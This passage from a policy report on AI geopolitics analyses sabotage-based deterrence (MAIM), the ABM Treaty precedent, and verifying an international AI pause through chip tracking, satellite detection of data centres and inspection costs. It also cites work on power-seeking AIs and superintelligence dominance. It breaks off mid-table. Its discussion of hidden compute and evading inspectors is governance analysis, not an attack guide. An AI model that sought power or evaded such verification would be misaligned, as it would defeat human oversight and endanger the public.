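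In the worked example, the threat is more credible than this suggests. At C = 1, without sabotage, a state whose rival is racing does best to race too, and expects 0.084. If it first attempts sabotage with a 53% chance of success, and races only if that fails, it expects about 0.30. It should therefore attempt sabotage as long as it puts the chance of causing a nuclear war, which it considers as bad as an AI catastrophe, below about 17%. Whether this is good news is debatable, since the deterrent relies on a rational government being willing to run a risk of that size.

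Governments have usually been more cautious when the target was strong. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the next month. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But China and the United States have nuclear weapons to fire back with, which Iran and Iraq did not.

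Critics also say that MAIM gains credibility from the comparison with nuclear deterrence but lacks its structure. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other would still have enough weapons to destroy it in return. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic because it depends on each side being ready to strike first. Wildeford and Delaney list the features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger, warning of an attack, certainty about who had launched it, and retaliation that would almost certainly succeed. They find that MAIM lacks several of these features and may lack the rest.

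Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is pre-emption and argue that their opponents are applying the wrong test. They say that because sabotage is not retaliation, a state does not need forces that can survive an attack, and its sabotage can deter others even if nobody can prove who was responsible. Their argument deals with two or three items on the list, but not with the problem of what should trigger sabotage. That problem matters more under pre-emption because a state must act on its own estimate of a future danger. For this reason, Mazarr and other RAND researchers fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

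The United States could also refuse to take part in MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney outline a policy in which it would harden its AI projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation against sabotage. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated MAIM. If one side can opt out in this way, supporters of MAIM cannot rely on its being the default.

### The treaty that kept both sides vulnerable

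MAIM lasts only while AI projects remain easy to damage. As a precedent, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) explains why the treaty restricted weapons that could only protect people. If one country builds a missile defence, its adversary has an incentive to build enough missiles to overwhelm it. A good enough defence might even tempt its owner to strike first and rely on it to stop any retaliation. NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, dates the first American proposal to 1967. The Soviet Union rejected it but offered to discuss defensive and offensive weapons together, and the United States agreed.

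The two sides signed the treaty on 26 May 1972. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* records that it barred them from defending their whole territory. After a 1974 amendment, each could keep a single site with 100 launchers. The treaty also barred both from developing defences based at sea, in the air or in space. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, each country checked the other with its own satellites and similar means, and a standing commission dealt with disputes.

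This was enough because missile defences are large. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials denied for years that it was a violation, but in 1989 they admitted it and agreed to take the radar down, and the treaty survived.

The ABM Treaty ended when the stronger party's aims changed. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Bush wanted defences against growing missile threats from other countries and did not accuse Russia of cheating. *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese, 2002) describes little ceremony or protest. The day after the treaty ended, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In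 2018 President Putin presented a set of new weapons designed to get past American defences and blamed the withdrawal for them.

A ban on hardening AI projects would be hard to verify, because much of the hardening consists of better locks and software, which satellites can't see. If hardening always required large excavations, a ban might last as long as the ABM Treaty did, almost thirty years. Governments also have good reasons to protect AI from thieves and terrorists, and Hendrycks and colleagues ask them to do so as part of nonproliferation. In principle, a government could keep terrorists out while leaving a way in for Chinese intelligence, but no company will want to disclose that its security has such a gap.

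The hardening may already be under way. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centres for running finished models that would protect those models from the most capable states, and finds that companies could build them now with proven technology. The design guards against tampering as well as theft, so wide use would weaken the lower rungs of the ladder, though it would not stop a missile. According to *Against racing to AGI*, security at large, well-funded frontier projects will plausibly become much stronger in any case.

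### Balance without threats of sabotage

Mazarr proposes the opposite method, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, each would make itself hard to hurt by dispersing and hardening its data centres and protecting its power grid, hospitals and ability to retaliate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled forces. They would neither race nor restrict the pace of progress.

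These resilience proposals reduce the winner's advantage, W, which is what a state loses by coming second, while sabotage reduces what it can expect from racing. If China could be sure that its missiles, banks and power stations would survive an American superintelligence, it would have less reason to race towards one itself or to attack the American project.

The two approaches conflict only over data centres, which must be exposed for MAIM to work but which Mazarr wants protected. A government could therefore harden its power grid and nuclear command while leaving its largest AI projects open to inspection and sabotage. In the worked example, both measures would lower the temptation to race.

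Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving slowly and unevenly. He expects thousands of small advances, earlier in some fields than others, and years of testing and manufacturing before most of them affect the balance of power. Neither side would then have to choose between attacking and submitting. But a state that followed his strategy would have no way to stop a rival that did leap ahead, because it would have promised not to attack and helped to make attack impractical. The acceleration that METR measured in October 2026 makes it harder to be confident that no such leap is coming.

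Supporters of decentralised AI would spread it further, among many companies, countries and specialised systems, so that no single failure or seizure of power could be decisive. They would apply the same principle to software by giving each component access only to what it needs, so that an intruder who breaks into one part cannot reach the rest. Engineers built the seL4 operating-system kernel this way, and it withstood expert hackers in tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

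### Whether several superintelligences would stay in balance

Even if several powers reach superintelligence, one of them might disable the others before they could protect themselves. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, examines this risk for AIs that seek power for themselves, but the same reasoning applies to states with obedient AIs.

In their model, the leader ends up alone if it can prepare an attack in less time than the laggard's delay plus the time the laggard needs to prepare a defence. How long each AI takes to become powerful doesn't affect the outcome, provided that it is the same for both. Attackers have the advantage in this model because a defender must make up for its late start as well as match the attacker's speed.

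The results depend heavily on the lag, and a balance needs either a short lag between rivals or slow attacks. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack that takes 6 days to prepare and a defence that takes 3, the leader is almost certain to end up alone. With a lag of 15 days and an attack that takes 30, the chance of that is about 0.3%. If the American lead over China were still 200 days when both reached this point, any attack that took less than 200 days to prepare would succeed, however good China was at defence.

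Defence might also improve with more money. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite work on computer security suggesting that small budgets favour the attacker. If each side can find only one flaw in a system, they will probably find different ones, so the attacker can get in. If the defender can afford to find and repair nearly all the flaws, the attacker is left with nothing to exploit. Heavy spending on defence could therefore make a balance more durable, but modest spending might achieve very little.

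A leader that could win may still hold back if failure would be bad enough. If victory is worth 1 to the leader, peace 0.5 and failure −1, it should attack only when its chance of success exceeds 75%. If failure is no worse than peace, it should attack at any chance of success. In one illustration, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the leader at least a 92% chance of success. At those odds, failure would have to be worth less than about −5 to deter an attack.

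Peace is also more likely when states are unsure who is ahead and when each has many rivals. A state unsure of its position has reason to build defences first, because if it is behind, an attack would probably come too late and leave it exposed. Relying on this uncertainty is a problem for MAIM, since inspections that showed who was building what would also show who was ahead. A state with many rivals must defeat all of them. If it has an independent 90% chance against each of four rivals, its chance of defeating all four is 66%.

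Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one. If only a tenth of AIs share human values, a single superintelligence has a 10% chance of doing so, whereas a large population would almost certainly include some that do. Humans might then survive by allying with them, much as small states survive by joining coalitions. The argument is weaker if AIs tend to share flaws, which may well be the case because companies use similar methods and train on one another's outputs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that prolonged war between superintelligences could kill human bystanders.

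### Why many competitors may still cut safety

Preventing dominance does not by itself make competitors careful about safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually increases the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* covers only two states but predicts that adding more would leave less room for restraint. Rendall and colleagues warn that striving to be first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation.

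Dispersing power among more states therefore makes conquest harder but catastrophe more likely. Going from two powers to five cuts a state's chance of defeating all its rivals from 90% to 66% in the calculation above. In the worked example, the same change raises the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe if they all race from 28% to 56%.

A successful balance also keeps leads small. Armstrong and colleagues found that when teams can see one another's progress, a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, so powers that stay level have almost no room for caution. MAIM may avoid this problem because it leaves states less to gain from winning. Below the threshold for sabotage, coming first might bring profits and some military advantage but not dominance, so a state has less reason to take safety risks to get there.

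Hendrycks and colleagues would let states sabotage a project for being reckless as well as for threatening to dominate. In theory, fear of sabotage would make companies more careful. But foreign governments can find out how many chips a company has more easily than how well it tests its models, so they would probably leave a careless company below the threshold to its own regulators.

### Signs that the balance is failing

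Some of these would appear years before a crisis, others perhaps only weeks:

- A state crosses a line that its rival had announced, and the rival does nothing. Later threats will then be less credible.
- Governments keep redefining the forbidden kind of automated research so that current practice stays just inside it.
- Leading companies move their most important work into data centres that foreign intelligence services cannot penetrate. If only missiles could still reach the work, deterrence would depend on the rung that states are least willing to use.
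- New methods let companies train frontier models on scattered or much smaller clusters, so that there is no longer a target whose loss would matter.
- Sabotage becomes routine, and both sides budget for it and carry on.
- Officials start to threaten power grids or ports because threats against AI projects have stopped working.
- A government withdraws from an agreement on inspections or hardening and cites a danger from some third country, as the United States did in 2001.
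- A project could gain a decisive lead in less time than its rivals need to notice and respond. In Gan's model of an agreed pause, states can sustain cooperation only up to a certain month, and that month comes sooner when a follower could catch up faster.

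## Whether cheating would be seen under each strategy

All three strategies depend on knowing what rivals are doing, but each requires different information. The parties to a pause must find out whether anyone is breaching the limits. A state that relies on deterrence can ignore most of what its rival does, but it has to recognise a bid for dominance early enough to sabotage it. A would-be monopolist needs to know how far ahead it is, so it must learn about its rivals' unreleased work as well as their products.

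A government can look for evidence of cheating in chip production, chips already in use, large data centres, the computations that chips perform, and research. Chip production is the easiest of these to watch, and research is the hardest.

### Chip production

Inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, because very few companies can make one. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies make the memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could monitor this supply chain today and that governments could halt production if monitoring failed. They do not think anyone could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

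Tracking chips after they leave the factory is harder, as the smuggling of American chips into China shows. One remedy is to check a chip's location remotely. Servers at known places send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a millisecond means the chip is less than 150 kilometres from the server. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that this needs better-protected chips, because someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended location checks but left the details open, according to TrendForce's *Trump's AI Action Plan Launches* (2025).

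Tracking chip production also requires China's consent, since China has its own chip factories. Under a pause, each government could send auditors to the other's factories. A state seeking a monopoly would have to estimate Chinese output from equipment sales and spies' reports.

### Chips already in use

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

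The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. In *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, partly by searching for very large data centres and partly by using the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. If they missed 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would stay hidden, less than a third of the number Koopmanschap and Barten expect.

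Much of the difference probably arises because governments that had signed a deal could demand sales records and enter buildings, which Epoch AI's researchers cannot do. But nobody has tried such a search, so nobody knows enough to justify a figure as precise as 98.5%. Planning for several hundred thousand missing chips, and perhaps a million, would be safer.

### Large data centres

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as an independent check on building permits and company announcements, which are not reliable enough alone. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites work well for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They rely mainly on a test in which software found every data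 centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is thin evidence for an exact limit, and intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller sites.

Cooling equipment reveals a large site. The last column of the table shows how long each site would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the MIRI draft treaty would allow for any training run. These times are based on the draft's rate, at which sixteen H100s need two years.

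| H100s at the site | Power | What a satellite would see | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A cooling plant far too big for the building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing unusual | 4 months |

The smallest site that satellites reliably find is therefore more than 600 times as large as the sixteen-chip clusters that the MIRI draft would regulate. Electricity records are also poor at identifying small sites. According to a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the smaller ones.

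A site that broke the limit would not necessarily be dangerous, however, since dozens of models had passed it by mid-2025. A training run a thousand times larger than the limit would occupy 10,000 chips for more than three years. The low limit gives inspectors a margin, because a cheat has to exceed it many times over to gain much, and a project big enough to do that quickly is easier to find. The margin shrinks as training becomes more efficient. It is also smaller against a government trying to hide something, since Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

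### What the chips are doing

A data centre that serves customers can look much like one that trains a forbidden model, so inspectors need evidence about the computations themselves. The owner could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could re-run some of them on a computer that both sides trust. If the results differ, the register is false. If the owner had falsely described 300 jobs, re-running a random sample of only 1% of all jobs would give inspectors a 95% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. Inspectors must also show that the registered jobs account for all the time the chips were running, because the owner could otherwise leave some jobs out.

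*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), sets out six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are human: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Baker and colleagues consider the human methods nearly ready, though of uncertain effectiveness. They expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

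Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might build and install monitoring devices beside existing chips in as little as several months, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread. Plan A predicts that the monitoring technology for its audited data centres ("whitesites") will take one to two years. That is possible if the devices work as hoped, but it leaves little time to test them against attack and fix the weaknesses.

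These assessments share some authorship, since Aaron Scher led the work on the MIRI draft and also contributed to the report by Harack and colleagues. Baker and colleagues include nobody from MIRI but judge the technology similarly.

A pause could begin before the devices were ready. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access, and that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips would stay switched off if inspectors could not verify their use. Inspectors can easily check that a chip is idle, but a lot of work would be lost if most of the world's AI chips had to stay idle for a year or more.

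### Research

Limits on research are the hardest to verify, because experiments can be small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a covert project would eventually have to test its ideas on more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to notice.

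Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on research, from whistleblower rewards to software that reads a company's code and flags forbidden work. Whistleblower schemes, interviews and ordinary intelligence gathering could begin soon. The automated methods need more development, and inspectors would need to be sure that the company had shown them all its code. Checking training runs at monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods would be among the most useful measures. It would stop a secret laboratory from using the world's largest clusters to apply what it had learned, though it would not reveal the laboratory itself.

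The more people a project employs, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each employee had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 500 staff would almost certainly be reported within the year, while one with 20 staff would have an 18% chance. The huge Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that 1% is too high for a closed state. Western governments learned of its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

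Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people would be worth watching. Watching them works only while AI research needs human experts. Once AI can do the research itself, a covert project needs chips and a capable model but hardly any staff, so fewer people could reveal it. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem and remains unsure how well governments could verify restrictions on research.

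### How far a hidden project could get

The AI Futures Project modelled what China might do with the chips that inspectors missed. It estimates with 80% confidence that a competent effort, begun a year before the deal, could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of cheating. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at that time and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the open effort starts with about 200 times as much compute for research.

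According to *Introducing Plan A*, a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. That estimate depends heavily on how fast AI methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, and the hidden project learned of every improvement, it could match the original 200-fold advantage in under five years. This would take ten years if the annual improvement slowed to about 1.7-fold. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires, so these figures can only test whether the decade is plausible. They suggest that it is, provided that the deal both counts chips and slows research.

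The plan tries to do this by getting most of its progress from extra chips and holding back new methods, because a covert project can copy methods but not chips. Members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about covert projects while writing and say they are still substantially uncertain. They are much more worried about a deal that begins after AI does most AI research, because a cheater would then start with a capable automated researcher. The doubling that METR measured at Anthropic in October 2026 suggests this point may not be far off.

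### Whether a bid for dominance would be visible

Under MAIM, states must notice a dangerous project in time to sabotage it, but they do not have to find every small cluster. Arnold's August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers gives four reasons to doubt that they would notice in time.

Intelligence agencies may miss important advances if they watch only what is easy to see, such as chips and data centres, because a better algorithm or more efficient use of data can matter as much. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, even though the United States had been following Chinese AI for years. Progress may also come in a burst too fast for analysts to interpret. At least a dozen American companies build frontier models, often at several sites, so there are many places to watch. Spying can itself cause a crisis, because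 an agent who reports on a rival's progress may also be stealing its work.

Arnold thinks that China could detect cheating more easily than the United States could. American companies are open and poorly protected, while Chinese ones work closely with a state that keeps its citizens under surveillance. However, Chinese companies publish many of their models, which American analysts can test. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* supports the point about American security. It describes a report circulated in the White House which warned that spies could steal or watch the models in today's leading data centres.

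These weaknesses matter more in a system where states answer suspicion with sabotage. Suppose that in a given year there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun a forbidden project. An intelligence agency would notice such a project 90% of the time, but it would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about a third of its alarms would then be correct. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1%, more than four fifths would be correct. These percentages are invented, but when real bids for dominance are rare, even a good agency will mostly raise false alarms.

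Arnold gives an example of how this might happen. American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Washington must then decide whether to wait for better evidence or attack, knowing that Beijing may be making the same calculation.

Abecassis, in the MIRI essay on the conditions for deterrence, sees the problem in the red line itself. Hendrycks would draw it at an intelligence recursion, but Abecassis argues that by then it is almost too late for a state to respond. An earlier line would be hard to define because AI abilities advance together. A model that a company builds to write better software will usually be better at AI research too. Even its developers cannot predict how good it will be, and they may improve it a great deal after training by giving it new tools. A foreign government would have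 to judge all this from stolen documents and overheard conversations.

Hendrycks replies that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals would be able to detect and disrupt it. He and his co-authors also expect AI to help with verification later, when development needs fewer chips and is less centralised. Arnold objects that the tools this requires do not yet exist and may arrive after the dangerous period has begun.

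METR's study of Anthropic found an acceleration that took place over months, as Hendrycks would expect. But METR needed internal data to measure it, and a foreign agency that counted chips would have missed it. So although Hendrycks is probably right that a recursion would leave evidence, a rival would need the company's records to find it, and could get them only through a good spy or an inspection agreement.

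### How well a leader can measure its lead

A state seeking a monopoly faces a similar problem when it compares itself with its rival. The estimate of a six-to-eight-month American lead is based on released models. Recorded Future (2025), a security intelligence company, took its earlier estimate of three to six months from public rankings, which are also based on released models. Neither estimate would account for a model that a rival had not released.

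A lead is less useful to a government that is unsure how large it is. Suppose a government's best guess is that it leads by seven months, with a standard deviation of two months. If it stops for six months to work on safety, it has a 31% chance of losing the lead. To keep that chance down to 5%, it could stop for only 3.7 months, just over half the time it could use if it knew its lead was seven months.

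The United States got an unusually clear signal that its nuclear monopoly had ended. Within days of the first Soviet test in August 1949, an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from it, but the signal came only after the Soviet Union had built a bomb. A rival's superintelligence might not produce any such signal, and its owner might have good reasons to keep it secret.

### What inspection gives away

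The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring itself often prevents an agreement. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their government in a war. If detecting cheating requires more access than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would gain from one.

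In AI, this trade-off gets worse as inspectors move from hardware towards research. Counting the chips in a building reveals little that a rival could use, but reading the code that runs on them can reveal a company's best methods, some of which an inspector could memorise. The same data centre may hold customers' private data and military plans. Two governments could therefore agree fairly easily to count each other's chips but fail to agree on how to check what the chips were doing.

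Harack and colleagues think that cryptography could remove much of the conflict. The monitored data centre would produce a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data it used. The code would not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. The owner would later send the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both governments had built and inspected. Computers there would check that the data matched the codes, test whether the work obeyed the rules, and send out only the result.

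Some current chips already have security features that could support this method. But nobody has built the neutral data centre, and each government would need to believe that the other's hackers could not get into it. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where the need for secrecy is greatest, and expect only limited verification there even after five years of work.

Publishing the research, as Plan A requires, would be a simpler solution because inspectors could not leak information that was already public. Outside scientists could then look for dangerous breakthroughs and judge whether a company's safety claims were sound. Rivals would also have less reason to suspect that a declared laboratory was hiding an advance.

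One commenter in the discussion of *AI 2040* argues against publication, on the grounds that most progress in AI has come from researchers who shared their ideas, so publishing would speed up the research that a pause is meant to slow. The commenter would instead restrict advanced knowledge to vetted researchers, as governments do with nuclear weapons, and have China and the United States place officials in each other's laboratories. The project replies that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but it is open to the idea if the political will appears and someone can reduce that harm.

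Publishing research makes declared laboratories easier to trust, but it also gives hidden ones new methods. Plan A allows a decade for a covert project, and that figure depends on limiting the project's access to such methods. A sensible compromise would be to publish safety research and test results widely and show new training methods only to inspectors, but this would bring back the risk of leaks that full publication was supposed to remove.

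### The price of a missed breach

Imperfect verification can deter cheating. In the worked example, with W = 1 and C = 1, a state that races while its rival pauses gets 0.615, compared with 0.5 if both pause. If the rival discovers the breach immediately and races too, the first state gets only 0.084. Cheating therefore has a lower expected payoff than pausing once the chance of discovery exceeds about 22%. At C = 0, where a government considers catastrophe no worse than total defeat, the chance has to exceed 66%. A government at C = 2 would not want to cheat even with no chance of discovery, but it would still want inspections to reassure it about its rival.

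In the same example, deterrence by sabotage needs better information, because a state must detect the project and then stop it. If sabotage works 80% of the time, the chance of detection has to exceed about 67% at C = 1 and 91% at C = 0. These thresholds are also high because the example assumes that a cheat caught under a pause sets off a race, whereas a state whose project is sabotaged returns to the status quo and loses only 0.1. A pause backed by the threat of both a race and sabotage could work with less reliable inspections.

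When detection fails, a state that has kept to a pause suffers most. At C = 1, it expects 0.5 and gets −0.065, because its rival races while it pauses. A small breach does far less harm, because a hidden project with a two-hundredth of the open effort's compute would not have the 90% chance of winning that the example gives a lone racer. Under MAIM, a state that overlooks a bid for dominance has kept its own frontier projects running, so it may be closer behind. But it relies on noticing one particular project, and has no second line of defence if it misses that project.

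A would-be monopolist that overlooks a rival's project loses less from not knowing, provided it was racing anyway. At C = 1, it expects 0.615 and gets 0.084, but it would have raced even if it had known about the rival. The mistake becomes serious if the leader has slowed down for safety because it believed nobody was close.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the strategy. Under a pause, a suspicion can lead to an inspection, which is unpleasant but settles many cases. Under the monopoly strategy, a leader that overestimates its rival may skip safety work it had time to do. Under MAIM, the response to a false alarm may be an attack on a data centre that was doing nothing forbidden.

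## How much time a state has to respond, and why it shrinks

The worked example assumed that a state could respond to a rival's breach as soon as it discovered one. In practice, inspectors may take months to find a hidden project, governments then have to agree on what the discovery means, and idle companies need time to return to full speed. Whether all of this fits into the response window depends on how fast the cheating state advances. A state that starts cheating later tends to advance faster, because by then there are more chips and better methods for using them.

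### How a pause runs out of time

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries developing AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with the follower six months behind the leader. In the model, compute doubles every six months in both countries. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles its speed. The follower also learns from the leader by copying, stealing or reading about its work. This diffusion, as Gan calls it, closes about a tenth of the gap each month.

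If the leader halts, the follower slows down as it catches up, because there is less left to copy. Suppose the follower is six steps behind and takes one step a month, of which 0.8 comes from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. At that pace it would catch up in six months, but it takes only 0.6 of a step a month when it is three steps behind, and just over 0.2 when it is almost level. Its catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (here 0.133) and u is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research (here 4). This gives 12 months, the same as Gan's fuller calculation.

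In a mutual pause, both countries' AI stops advancing but their data centres keep growing. After two years, a follower that secretly resumed work would do its own research four times as fast. In the simple formula, u falls to 1 and the catch-up time falls to about 5.2 months, compared with 5.74 months in Gan's full model. The gap between the two countries is the same, but the leader has less than half the time to discover the breach and restart. Its response window is the catch-up time minus the time the restart takes.

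Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough inspection to deter a breach. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0. A breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that attempts it if the other doesn't respond in time, but if inspectors catch it in time, the result is a race. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of being caught within the window is enough to remove the temptation, because cheating is then worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as pausing. As the window shortens, inspectors must work faster to keep that chance at 32%, and the cost rises in proportion. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, the amount it gains by pausing instead of racing.

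| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of inspection to each country | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

In month 18.9, the window has shrunk to 6.89 months and the cost reaches 1.5. After that, both countries would rather race than bear it.

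Halving the cost of inspection keeps the agreement going until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that a party that cheated could not overtake the other before the scheduled restart. Doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the first day. The agreement fails in month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and in month 10.9 if it needs two. Committing the follower to as much safety research as the leader does extends the agreement to month 25.5, because it makes the pause safer and therefore worth more to both parties.

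A treaty that required any breach to be detected within a year would be adequate at first. A year later, inspectors who found a breach after ten months would meet that requirement but still be too late. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time, or an earlier restart. Gan also points out that deterring a cheat is easier than stopping one. With only the minimum inspection needed to deter cheating, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

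### How far to trust the dates

Gan assumes the inputs, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspection, and admits that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. In the model, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's early progress, but that figure follows from the other assumptions and nobody has measured it.

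What moves the date is more useful to know than the date itself. Rivals have less time to respond when they are more evenly matched. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and doesn't need to copy closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and at Gan's baseline cost no agreement between the two can begin. If the countries are level, one that cheats moves ahead at once, so an agreement can hold only if a short lead is harmless. The agreement lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes twelve months to build, and never starts if it takes six. This is awkward for Plan A, which attracts China by offering a tie. A tie gives each side less time to respond if the other cheats, and the plan's final pause is supposed to last about five years.

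Fear of catastrophe can also weaken an agreement. The leader deters cheating by threatening to restart, but in Gan's simulation a race from the first day carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause. A leader that believed those figures would rather let a cheater get ahead than join the race, and a follower, knowing this, would have little reason to comply. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race somewhat less dangerous, and the agreement fails in month 10.4. The governments most willing to sign a pause may therefore be poor at enforcing it if their only penalty is to start racing again.

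Other considerations give the parties more time. Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. Roughly rescaling for the slower growth would move month 18.9 to about month 26. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader but still loses, because the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. Being overtaken therefore need not be the lasting defeat that Gan assumes, and the time available to respond matters as much as Gan suggests only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for crippling the rival's project.

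### When hidden chips catch up

In Gan's model, a compliant pause stops all research into more capable AI, and the window shrinks only because of new chips. In a real pause, researchers would probably still find some better methods, which would shorten the window even if nobody made another chip. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single scale of ability using their scores on 38 tests. They estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

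In an example constructed for this report, inspectors miss 1.5% of the world's AI chips, as Plan A expects, and the number of chips then stays fixed. The whole stock is about 67 times as powerful as the hidden part. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, the hidden chips could do whatever the whole stock could do at the start after ln 67/ln 6, or about 2.3, years. At twofold a year, this would take about 6 years.

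Estimates of how fast algorithms become more efficient differ widely. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match a well-known image classifier fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model might fall much faster, by a factor of 60 each year. A commenter objects that this estimate depends largely on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

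| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Time for 1.5% of chips to match the original stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown | 8.1 years |
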